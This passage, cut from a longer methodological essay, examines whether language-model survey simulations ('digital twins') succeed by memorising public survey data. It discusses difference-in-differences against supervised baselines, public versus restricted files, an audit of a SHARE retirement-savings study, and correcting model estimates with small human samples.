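| GlobalOpinionQA | 140 | 13 | 11 | 12 | 13.6 points |
| All older questions | 961 | 23 | 19 | 21 | 10.2 points |
| New polls, United States | 149 | 54 | 36 | 44 | 6.7 points |
| New polls, elsewhere | 101 | 44 | 28 | 27 | 7.4 points |
| All new polls | 250 | 49 | 32 | 35 | 7.0 points |

Across all sixteen models, worth ranged from 6 to 23 respondents on the older questions and from 7 to 49 on the new ones. The models did better on polls they could not have seen, which is the opposite of what memorisation would produce. Bang and colleagues attribute this to the new polls coming mainly from the United States and Western Europe, where all the models are more accurate. We therefore can't use the overall averages to determine how much memorisation contributed to the older scores.

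The two model rankings were almost identical, with a rank correlation of 0.98. This suggests that the older questions are a reasonable guide to which model is best, but it is weak evidence about memorisation. Fable 5.2 came first on both sets, so memorising every GSS table could not have raised its rank on the older questions.

Comparing two models on the same questions is more informative. Fable 5.2's typical error was 0.7 points smaller than GPT-6 Astra's on new American polls and 3.9 points smaller on the GSS. Easier questions can't readily explain the larger gap on the GSS, since both models answered the same ones. Estimates for subgroups show a similar pattern. For twenty groups in the GSS, Fable 5.2's estimates were as accurate as a sample of 169 respondents per group, compared with 60 for Astra. For party groups in the new polls, the figures were 35 and 24.

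Memorised GSS percentages are a plausible explanation, and Bang and colleagues raise the possibility themselves. But worth is very sensitive to single misses when errors are small. If all 21 questions split 60/40, one miss of ten points would cut the figure from 345 to about 210.

The gain from sibling items also shows that using new data doesn't prevent leakage through the prompt. On 61 questions from weekly polls held after training, putting half of the same poll's results in the prompt, including at least one sibling item, made Fable 5.2 as accurate as a sample of 125 respondents, up from 23. On a 60/40 question, that would reduce its typical error from 10.2 to 4.4 percentage points. Training exposure cannot account for any of the gain, because only the prompt changed.

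These results all concern percentages, and the prompts described populations rather than individual people. The study can therefore provide evidence about whether a model memorised aggregate figures, but not about whether it retained a particular respondent's record.

### Familiar questions and unfamiliar ones

Verasight, a company that sells human survey data, tested whether simulated respondents do worse on questions that pollsters rarely ask. It has a commercial interest in the answer, but it published the wording of every question alongside the error, so readers can judge the comparison.

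Morris, Leff and Enns (2026) report the latest of these tests in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*. They built 1,000 agents from US census records. Because the census doesn't ask about politics, they used statistical models trained on about 15,000 real interviews to give each agent a likely party, ideology and past vote. GPT-5.4 estimated how each agent would answer 16 questions. The agents were not survey-anchored, because no agent's prompt contained a set of answers that all came from one real person.

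The estimates were off by 1.8 points on which party people would vote for in Congress and 2.1 points on approval of President Trump, but by 12.8 points on how much people had heard about a recent US strike in Venezuela. Verasight says the method works only on "the questions everyone already polls".

Memorised poll results and inference would both produce that pattern. Morris and colleagues point out that party, ideology and past vote account for over 95% of the variation in presidential approval and congressional vote, and each prompt included all three. Among the other questions, the more familiar ones did not consistently have lower errors. The error was 8.8 points on statehood for Washington, DC, which pollsters have asked about for years, but 4.6 points on whether recent military operations against Iran were a good use of public money. Verasight's earlier *Synthetic Sampling Report II*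 found an error of 11.3 points on immigration, another subject that pollsters often ask about. The size of the error seems to depend at least as much on how well party loyalty predicts the answer as on how often pollsters have asked the question.

The Pew Research Center, which runs its own polls, published its negative verdict on digital twins in September 2026. The full report, Smith's *Silicon Samples and Synthetic Surveys* (2026), examines "timely and topical" questions separately. This is useful, but a model may do badly on those questions because its training data lacks the relevant news, rather than because it lacks earlier poll results.

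Another Pew finding bears more directly on memorisation. In a chapter of the same report, *AI survey samples poorly replicate human public opinion* (Smith, 2026) describes how simulated respondents exaggerated the differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal. A model that had memorised the published breakdowns and used them would get those differences about right. This suggests that the twins were not reproducing Pew's tables, though the model may have memorised them without using them when answering as one person.

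### New answers from people with known histories

In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) report the test closest to respondent 412's case. They worried that the well-known surveys and experiments used in earlier tests of twins might overlap with the models' training data. So they invited back the people who had each given Toubia and colleagues 500 answers, and 1,784 of them took part in at least one of 19 new studies. These covered 164 outcomes, such as attitudes to hiring algorithms and willingness to share misinformation. Each person's twin answered the same questions.

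Accuracy here gives partial credit for near misses. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the twin is off by one-sixth of the scale and scores 0.833.

| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Average correlation with real answers |
|---|---|---|
| Full history of over 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
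| (Random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.001 |

An accuracy of 0.748 is only slightly higher than the 0.734 that the model reached with no information about the person. The full history didn't significantly improve accuracy over demographics alone, but it did make the twins somewhat better at predicting who would give higher and lower answers, though the correlation was still low, at 0.197.

These results show what twins can do when record memorisation of the target answers is impossible, because the answers didn't exist until the study took place. They do not rule out aggregate memorisation, since some of the 19 studies used established experiments whose usual results are in the literature. The others were unpublished or newly designed. Comparing the twins' accuracy on established and new experiments, for the same people, would be a good test of whether published findings help the twins.

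Earlier twins probably succeeded because the survey answers they were given were closely related to the questions they had to predict. The GSS contains many questions on related subjects, so one part of it helps to predict another, whereas a personality test gives little indication of what someone thinks of hiring algorithms. Memorisation alone does not explain the earlier results, because the answers in Park and colleagues' study were also private, yet agents given a survey history were nine points more accurate than those given only demographics.

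Peng and colleagues have since made their data public, so anyone who repeats the test with a newer model will have to check again whether the data were released after that model's training cutoff.

### Are the new questions just harder?

Suppose agents score 72% on an old public survey and 66% on a new one. The six-point drop could come from memorisation, but the new questions might also be harder to predict. They may have more answer options, divide people more evenly or be less related to the history.

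A supervised baseline can help to separate the two explanations, because harder questions lower its accuracy too, while training exposure cannot raise it.

| | Exposed questions | New questions | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | 72% | 66% | 6 points |
| Supervised baseline | 70% | 66% | 4 points |

The baseline's drop of four points is an estimate of how much harder the new questions are. Subtracting it from the agent's drop gives

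(72 − 66) − (70 − 66) = 2 points,

which is the part consistent with memorisation. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. If every memorised answer is correct and the agent would otherwise have been right 70% of the time, two points would mean that it had memorised about 2 ÷ 30 = 7% of the answers.

The main assumption is that, without exposure, the agent's accuracy would have fallen by the same four points as the baseline. This is doubtful when the new questions concern recent events. The baseline is fitted to answers from hundreds of people who have already reacted to the event, while the agent's training data may not mention it. The agent's accuracy would then fall further than the baseline's even if the agent had memorised nothing.

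Bang and colleagues' results suggest that this problem was small in the weekly polls they studied. When they gave Fable 5.2 the results of 29 questions on other subjects that American pollsters had asked in the same week, its worth rose only from 30 to 31 respondents. Results from the same survey raised it to 54. However, poll results are not a complete substitute for the news.

The baseline also needs comparable data in both surveys. Park and colleagues' boosted trees were almost three points less accurate when trained on 200 people instead of about 840. If the new survey is much smaller than the old one, the baseline will lose accuracy, the questions will look harder than they are, and the subtraction will underestimate memorisation. The researcher can avoid this by training the baseline on the same number of people in both surveys. The histories should also be similar in length and contain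 similar numbers of sibling items, or prompt leakage will differ between the surveys.

A percentage point of accuracy may not mean the same thing at different levels of accuracy. On questions where nearly everyone agrees, the agent and the baseline may both be right 95% of the time, which leaves almost no room for memorisation to help. Matching old and new questions on the baseline's accuracy before comparing them reduces this problem.

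Finally, a two-point difference may be due to chance. Thousands of respondents don't help much if there are few questions, because the agent's advantage over the baseline varies from question to question. Suppose its standard deviation is five points and each survey has 40 questions. The standard error of the difference is then 5 × √(1/40 + 1/40) = 1.1 points, so a difference of two points is suggestive at best.

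Even a clear difference wouldn't prove that the model had memorised the survey. People have had years to discuss the subjects of an old questionnaire, so a model may have learned about opinions on them without having seen the results. A baseline trained only on survey answers cannot correct for that. The remedy is to compare surveys that were publicly available with surveys of the same age that were not.

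### Public files and restricted files

Dasanaike (2026), in *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research*, made such a comparison with American voter registration files. The task was to predict a voter's race from their full name and county. The Florida and North Carolina files are the most common test data for this problem, so a model might have memorised their rows. The Alabama and South Carolina files also record race, but nobody has posted them publicly.

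The conventional baseline combines census figures on surnames with the racial make-up of the voter's county. A stronger version also uses first and middle names. Dasanaike tested 35 models and both baselines on 2,000 voters from each state. Averaging each pair of states gives:

| | Florida and North Carolina (public) | Alabama and South Carolina (never posted) | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 80.1% | 74.1% | 6.0 points |
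| Claude Opus 4.8 | 80.2% | 75.1% | 5.1 points |
| Baseline with all names | 78.9% | 72.9% | 6.0 points |
| Baseline with surname only | 68.5% | 63.7% | 4.8 points |

The models' accuracy fell by five or six points on the restricted files, but the baseline with all names also lost six points, so the difference-in-differences is zero for Gemini and slightly negative for Claude. Without the baselines, the drop would have looked like good evidence of memorisation. Gemini's drop is 1.2 points larger than the weaker baseline's, but with 2,000 voters per state, sampling error alone could produce a difference of that size. Dasanaike also reports that accuracy held up for voters who registered after the models' training cutoffs and for invented names that appear in no file.

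This is encouraging for survey-anchored agents, because lookup should be easier with voter files than with survey data. A full name and a county often identify a voter, and the answer is in the same row. But voter files contain millions of rows, and each may appear only a few times in the training data. A model could be more likely to retain a small survey file that many students have copied.

Survey archives allow an even closer comparison when they release most of a file but restrict some items. If respondent 412's answers on trust are public and her answers on health are not, a researcher with access to both can compare an agent's accuracy on the two sets, again subtracting the baseline's difference. The respondents, interview and model are the same for both sets, but the questions differ. Archives tend to restrict sensitive questions, so the baseline is still needed to account for any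 difference in how hard the two sets are to predict.

### Unpublished experiments and date-limited models

The same idea applies to experiments. Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (cited by Bang and colleagues) found that language models can predict the average effects of treatments in social science experiments. A model might do this by remembering published findings, which it cannot do for experiments with unpublished results. Similar scores on both kinds of experiment would suggest that memory contributes little.

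The two groups need careful matching. Journals prefer striking results, so unpublished experiments may have smaller effects, which are harder to rank correctly, and a model could do worse on them without having memorised anything. Experiments that the same team ran in the same period, some published before the cutoff and some after, would make a better comparison. Both comparisons use average effects, so neither can show whether a model has memorised individual participants' answers.

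A researcher can also use the same survey to compare different models. Suppose a developer trains two models in the same way, one on text written up to the end of 2018 and the other on text up to the end of 2020. The results of respondent 412's survey came out in 2019, so only the second model's training text could include them. Both models answer the same questions about the same people, so neither gets a harder set. Among practical designs, this comes closest to the experiment of Zhang and colleagues, who trained models with and without particular documents.

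The second model was also trained on other text from those two years, including the news. To allow for this, the researcher can also test both models on a private survey from 2019. If the later model gains four points on the public survey and three on the private one, general knowledge probably accounts for three of the four points, and exposure to the public survey for at most about one.

Date-limited models also make old surveys usable again. A model trained only on text from before 2019 can be tested fairly on any survey released since, without waiting for new fieldwork. This works only if the text is dated correctly, and a web page dated 2017 may contain a paragraph added in 2021. Researchers who train their own models can usually afford only small ones. Larger models tend to memorise more, so finding no effect of memorisation in a small date-limited model would not rule one out in a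 large commercial model.

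## An audit of one published study, step by step

Garzón and colleagues, most of whom work for the insurer AXA, wanted to know whether agents could predict how people think about saving for retirement. They compared agents given only seven demographic facts about a person with agents also given the person's survey history. Their appendix lists the prompts, the excluded questions and the settings of the supervised baseline, so an outsider can audit the study without rerunning it.

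### Three tests with one model

The main test used the Survey of Health, Ageing and Retirement in Europe (SHARE), which interviews people aged 50 and over in 28 countries. Garzón and colleagues built agents for respondents in France, Germany and Spain. Each history contained about 175 questions and answers on subjects such as health, work and money. The researchers tested the agents on 15 target items, five on retirement and money and ten on other subjects. Each item included roughly 1,000 to 2,000 people, and the whole test included 5,461.

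The same SHARE agents then answered five questions from a 2023 Eurobarometer poll on financial literacy, which had surveyed about 1,000 adults in each country. The researchers compared the agents' answers with the published percentages for each country.

For the last test, they built 270 agents from the 2004 GSS, with an average of 465 answers each. The agents rated 22 statements from a 2005 study by Jacobs-Lawson and Hershey, who had asked 270 working Americans aged 25 to 45 about their retirement savings, financial knowledge, attitude to risk and outlook on the future. The test was whether the relationships between these measures would reappear among the agents.

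All the agents ran on Qwen 3 14B, a fairly small open model, on the researchers' own computers.

### Closer to the crowd than to the person

Histories helped in the SHARE test. The mean TVD fell from 0.422 with demographics alone to 0.280 with histories, and the agents with histories came closer to the real distribution on 12 of the 15 items.

For an audit, the individual scores matter more. The researchers used correlation for numerical answers and weighted F1, which runs from 0 to 1, for the rest. An agent gets a high F1 for an answer option if it correctly identifies most of the people who chose it and seldom assigns it to anyone else. Weighted F1 averages these scores across the options, counting popular ones more.

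The supervised baseline was a random forest, trained separately for each target item. These are nine of the 15 results:

| Target item | Measure | Agent with demographics | Agent with history | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General health | F1 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| Quality of memory | F1 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Time period that matters most in planning savings | F1 | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
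| Willingness to take financial risks | F1 | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Needing help to read medical instructions | F1 | 0.28 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| Vigorous exercise | F1 | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.49 |
| Compound interest sum | F1 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.42 |
| Life satisfaction | Correlation | 0.31 | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Chance of working full-time after 63 | Correlation | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.44 |

The agents with histories beat the forests on the first four items, by 0.01 to 0.04, and lost on the other 11. On the item about working after 63, the forest was much better at telling people apart, but its TVD was worse, at 0.60 against the agent's 0.33. A forest that predicts numbers gives each person an average of similar people's answers, so it rarely predicts the extreme answers that many people gave.

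The agents' four wins are not evidence of memorisation, partly because the forests were small. Garzón and colleagues tried between 5 and 50 trees, each at most seven levels deep, whereas common software builds 100 trees of unlimited depth by default. Even on the people it was trained on, the forest for general health scored only 0.45, the same as the agents. Larger forests might have won on all 15 items.

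The published figures also suggest that some forests had learned little beyond the most common answer. If a share p of people choose the most common answer, a model that gives that answer to everyone has a TVD of 1 − p and a weighted F1 of 2p²/(1 + p). With p at 83%, those scores are 0.17 and 0.75, and the forest for medical instructions scored 0.17 and 0.74. The forest for memory also scored almost exactly what a constant guess would score if 55% of people gave the most common answer. The paper doesn't report this baseline. If the forest for medical instructions was in effect a constant guess, the agents' score of 0.67 on that item was worse than that of a model with no information about individuals.

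### Did the histories give the answers away?

In the SHARE test, the researchers removed only the target item from the history. They acknowledge that keeping closely related questions "might enhance performance", but say that choosing which ones to remove would require subjective expert judgment. They also point out that the forests had the same related questions. The comparison with the forests is therefore fair, but it doesn't show how well the agents would predict a question with no closely related ones in the history.

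The SHARE questionnaire shows what the siblings probably were. Histories reduced TVD most for needing help with medical instructions (from 0.638 to 0.145) and for general health (from 0.514 to 0.132). For general health, the likely siblings are the questions asked immediately afterwards, about long-term illness and how much health problems limit people's activities. For medical instructions, they are questions about how well people read and whether they can see newspaper print clearly. Interviewers ask about reading only at a person's first SHARE interview, so many histories would have lacked that answer. The list of diagnosed illnesses was probably missing too, because the researchers left out some questions whose answers spanned several columns of the data file.

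None of these siblings contains the answer. People with a long-term illness may still call their health good, and an F1 of 0.45 is far below what copying would produce. Having a sibling also didn't guarantee a good prediction. The agents scored only 0.36 on the question about vigorous exercise, even though the next question is about moderate exercise and has the same four options. So the agents were probably using siblings to infer answers rather than copying them, and they might do considerably worse on a new subject.

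Follow-up questions can leak an answer more directly. SHARE interviewers ask how bad a person's pain is only if the person has said they are troubled by pain. If the severity answer stays in the history, it reveals the hidden answer to the first question. Pain was not one of the 15 targets, but this mistake is easy to make when a program extracts the histories from more than 3,000 variables, as it did here.

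The researchers also used one of the 15 target items, whether a household could make ends meet, to represent income in the demographic profile. The demographics-only agents scored 0.25 on this item, so their prompts presumably left the answer out. That would have given them six facts about each person instead of seven and made the histories look slightly more useful by comparison.

For the Eurobarometer test, Garzón and colleagues removed overlapping SHARE questions. Their list has ten entries, all from the arithmetic section, such as working out a sale price or repeatedly subtracting 7 from 100. This protects the two Eurobarometer questions on interest and inflation. Nothing on the list relates to the other three, which ask how long people could pay their bills without their main income, how confident they are of having enough money in retirement, and whether they check that they can afford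 things before buying them. The histories could still include an answer about whether the household makes ends meet, which is relevant to all three. The paper lists no exclusions for the GSS agents.

### Could Qwen have seen the surveys?

Neither the discussion nor the appendix reports a test for memorisation. The researchers did check whether the results changed when they repeated the prompts, altered the answer format or used two other open models, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1. Similar results from another model don't rule out memorisation, because both models may have been trained on the same web pages.

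SHARE's *Conditions of Use* require every user to register, use the data only for science and not share copies, except that teachers may give a teaching version to students who have signed the same statement as other users. Garzón and colleagues therefore could not send histories to a commercial model on a provider's servers. Running Qwen locally kept the records out of future training data, but it does not show whether Qwen's developers already had them.

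A user could still have broken the rules, for example by pasting records into a chatbot. The *AI Policy Statement* (2026) of NSHAP, an American survey of older people, bans uploads to public AI platforms because these may keep the data and use them for training. The dates don't rule out exposure either. Interviews ended in October 2022, according to SHARE's *Wave 9* page. Garzón and colleagues used a data release from 2024, and Qwen 3 appeared in 2025.

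The prompts would also have made it easy for a model to recognise the survey. They described it as "a survey of health, ageing and retirement in Europe" and kept the questionnaire's exact wording, including an instruction to the interviewer to note the respondent's sex. SHARE publishes its questionnaires in many languages, so Qwen may well have been trained on that wording.

The best evidence against record memorisation is that the agents rarely repeated people's mistakes. One target item asked how much €2,000 would grow to after two years at 10% interest. Many respondents got it wrong or said they didn't know. The demographics-only agents gave the correct answer, €2,420, almost every time. Agents with histories made a few more errors, but far fewer than real people, and didn't reproduce the "don't know" answers. So the agents can't have been retrieving many people's recorded answers to this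 question, though they could have retrieved a few.

Aggregate memorisation probably doesn't explain why histories helped. Both kinds of agent ran on the same model, so any percentages it had memorised were available to both. An average TVD of 0.280 is also much too high for agents reproducing published results.

### Public results, private people

The Eurobarometer and GSS tests have an advantage because no record could have supplied the answers. The SHARE respondents' histories are not linked to any Eurobarometer answers, and the GSS respondents never rated the 22 statements. Even a model that had memorised the whole 2004 GSS would have had to infer those ratings. But the Eurobarometer percentages and the findings of the 2005 study are public, so the model could have memorised them.

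The agents' errors suggest that they were not using memorised Eurobarometer percentages. They answered the questions on interest and inflation correctly more often than the survey respondents did, and neither kind of agent matched how long people said they could pay their bills. On confidence about retirement, agents with histories chose the most common answer even more often than those without.

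The GSS replication needs a closer look because Garzón and colleagues present it as evidence that histories capture relationships that demographics miss. They predicted savings from the other three measures, then added interactions to test whether the effect of one measure depends on another. The coefficients below are standardised, so their sizes can be compared.

| Predictor of saving | Real people, 2005 | Agents with demographics | Agents with histories |
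|---|---|---|---|
| Financial knowledge | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.83 |
| Future outlook | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.09 |
| Risk tolerance | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.05 (not significant) |
| Risk tolerance × future outlook | 0.13 | −0.02 (not significant) | −0.09 |
| All three together | −0.19 | −0.05 (not significant) | −0.09 |

Only the agents with histories produced significant interactions, but their three-way interaction was half the original size, and their interaction between risk and outlook had the opposite sign. They also produced a significant interaction between knowledge and outlook that did not exist among the real people. The demographics-only agents were closer to the original study on the three main effects.

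The model could hardly have reproduced the interactions from memory of the 2005 findings. It answered for one person at a time, so it would have had to vary its answers across 270 people in a way that produced the right statistical pattern. The main effects are easier to produce from memory, since a model trained on text saying that knowledgeable people save more can apply this to each person in turn. But it could have learned this from any book on personal finance, not just from the 2005 findings.

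### The cheapest next test

| Test | Explanations still open | Cheapest way to narrow them |
|---|---|---|
| SHARE | Inference that depends on siblings, inference that doesn't, and a small amount of record memorisation | Remove the likely siblings for the two items that gained most |
| Eurobarometer | Inference and aggregate memorisation | Compare the agents with Europeans over 50 instead of all adults |
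| GSS replication | General knowledge, memorised findings and chance | Ask Qwen what the 2005 study found, then repeat the analysis with other GSS respondents |

For SHARE, removing the siblings would take about 2,200 new predictions and two retrained forests. If the agents lost most of their advantage over demographics, the headline result would mainly apply to questions with close relatives in the survey. Record memorisation needs a separate check, such as asking the model to complete rows of the data file. Because Qwen runs locally, the researchers could do this without sending the records to anyone. If they found no sign of memorisation, they could change an answer, such as the one on long-term illness, and see whether the predictions change accordingly. Alternatively, they could compare the agents' results on this wave with those on a later one, using a better forest to adjust for difficulty.

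The Eurobarometer comparison would need no new predictions if the Commission's data can be broken down by age. The SHARE agents represent people over 50, while the published percentages cover everyone aged 18 and over. Agents that infer well should match the older group better. A closer match with the general public would suggest that the model had memorised the published percentages. If no breakdown is available, the researchers could ask Qwen for the five sets of percentages in each country, once with the poll's name and once without.

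For the GSS replication, a few prompts would show whether Qwen can state the direction of the interactions in the 2005 study. Repeating the analysis with another 270 respondents would then show whether the interactions were due to chance, which is a real possibility because the researchers tested four interactions with a single sample.

### What a study should report

Most of this audit's open questions would have closed if the paper had included a few more details. A study of survey-anchored agents should report:

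- the exact model, its stated training cutoff, the dates of the runs and whether the model could search the web
- when the survey's records, percentages and questionnaire each became available, and to whom
- every question removed from the history for each target item, including follow-ups that only some people answer, and the scores with and without sibling items
- individual accuracy as well as percentages, alongside a constant guess, demographics-only agents, a well-tuned supervised baseline and, where possible, test-retest agreement
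- at least one recall probe, with proof that it can detect something the model is known to have memorised
- a comparison with altered histories or with answers that the model cannot have seen
- whether the claim concerns the same survey, new people or new questions

### When memorisation remains possible

The simplest response is to limit the claim. Garzón and colleagues have good evidence that, for existing SHARE questions, histories that include related answers help Qwen match the distribution of real answers better than demographics do. Their SHARE test does not show how accurately the agents would predict answers to a question on a subject that SHARE doesn't cover. The paper's conclusion, which warns against relying on demographics alone, mostly stays within these limits.

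A researcher who needs a trustworthy percentage can instead correct the agents' estimate with fresh human answers. Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2026), in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, tested this on an American diet survey and two questions from the American Trends Panel. The researcher puts the target item to a small random sample of people, measures how far the model's predictions for them are off, and adjusts the estimate for everyone:

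corrected estimate = λ × (average prediction for everyone else) + average of (real answer − λ × prediction) in the sample.

The weight λ lies between 0 and 1 and determines how much the estimate relies on the model. At 0, the estimate is the average of the human answers. Suppose λ is 1 and agents predict that 65% of a population would answer "Not much" about trust in parliament. The researcher asks 500 people, for whom the agents also predicted 65%, and finds that 55% give that answer. The correction is −10 points, so the final estimate is 55%.

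Without correction, the four ways of generating answers had average errors of 35% to 86% of the true value. With 100 human answers and a value of λ chosen to minimise uncertainty, the average error fell to between 2.8% and 5.4%. Most of this improvement came from the human answers, since the average λ was only 0.05 to 0.3, depending on the question. The model made the estimate slightly more precise, and at best, combining it with 100 human answers gave the same precision as about 114 human answers alone.

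The correction applies to the overall estimate and leaves each person's prediction as wrong as before. It can also make estimates for subgroups less accurate. When Krsteski and colleagues applied the overall correction to men and women in the diet survey, the error fell for men but rose from 4.6% to 7.3% for women.

The method also depends on the model being as wrong about the sample as it is about everyone else. For this reason, Krsteski and colleagues never corrected a model with the same answers they had used to fine-tune it. Memorisation from the original training causes the same problem, but the researcher may not know about it. In the example above, suppose the 500 answers came from a public file and the model had memorised 60% of them, but no one else's. Its predictions for the sample would then average 0.6 × 55% + 0.4 × 65% = 59%. The correction would shrink to −4 points, and the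 final estimate would be 61% instead of 55%. In general,

remaining error = λ × (share memorised in the sample − share memorised among everyone else) × the model's error without memorisation.

The researcher would get no warning. Because the model looks accurate on the sample, the usual method of choosing λ would give it more weight, and the margin of error would narrow around the wrong number.

As with tests of accuracy, memorisation does no harm here if the model has memorised the same share of both groups. This protects the results of Krsteski and colleagues, who drew their 100 people at random from the same survey as the people whose answers they were estimating. Memorised percentages also usually do little harm, because they shift the predictions for both groups alike. Memorisation is a danger when researchers correct with an old public file and then apply the agents to people outside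 it. The safest correction sample is a random selection of the people the estimate is about, interviewed after the model's training has ended.
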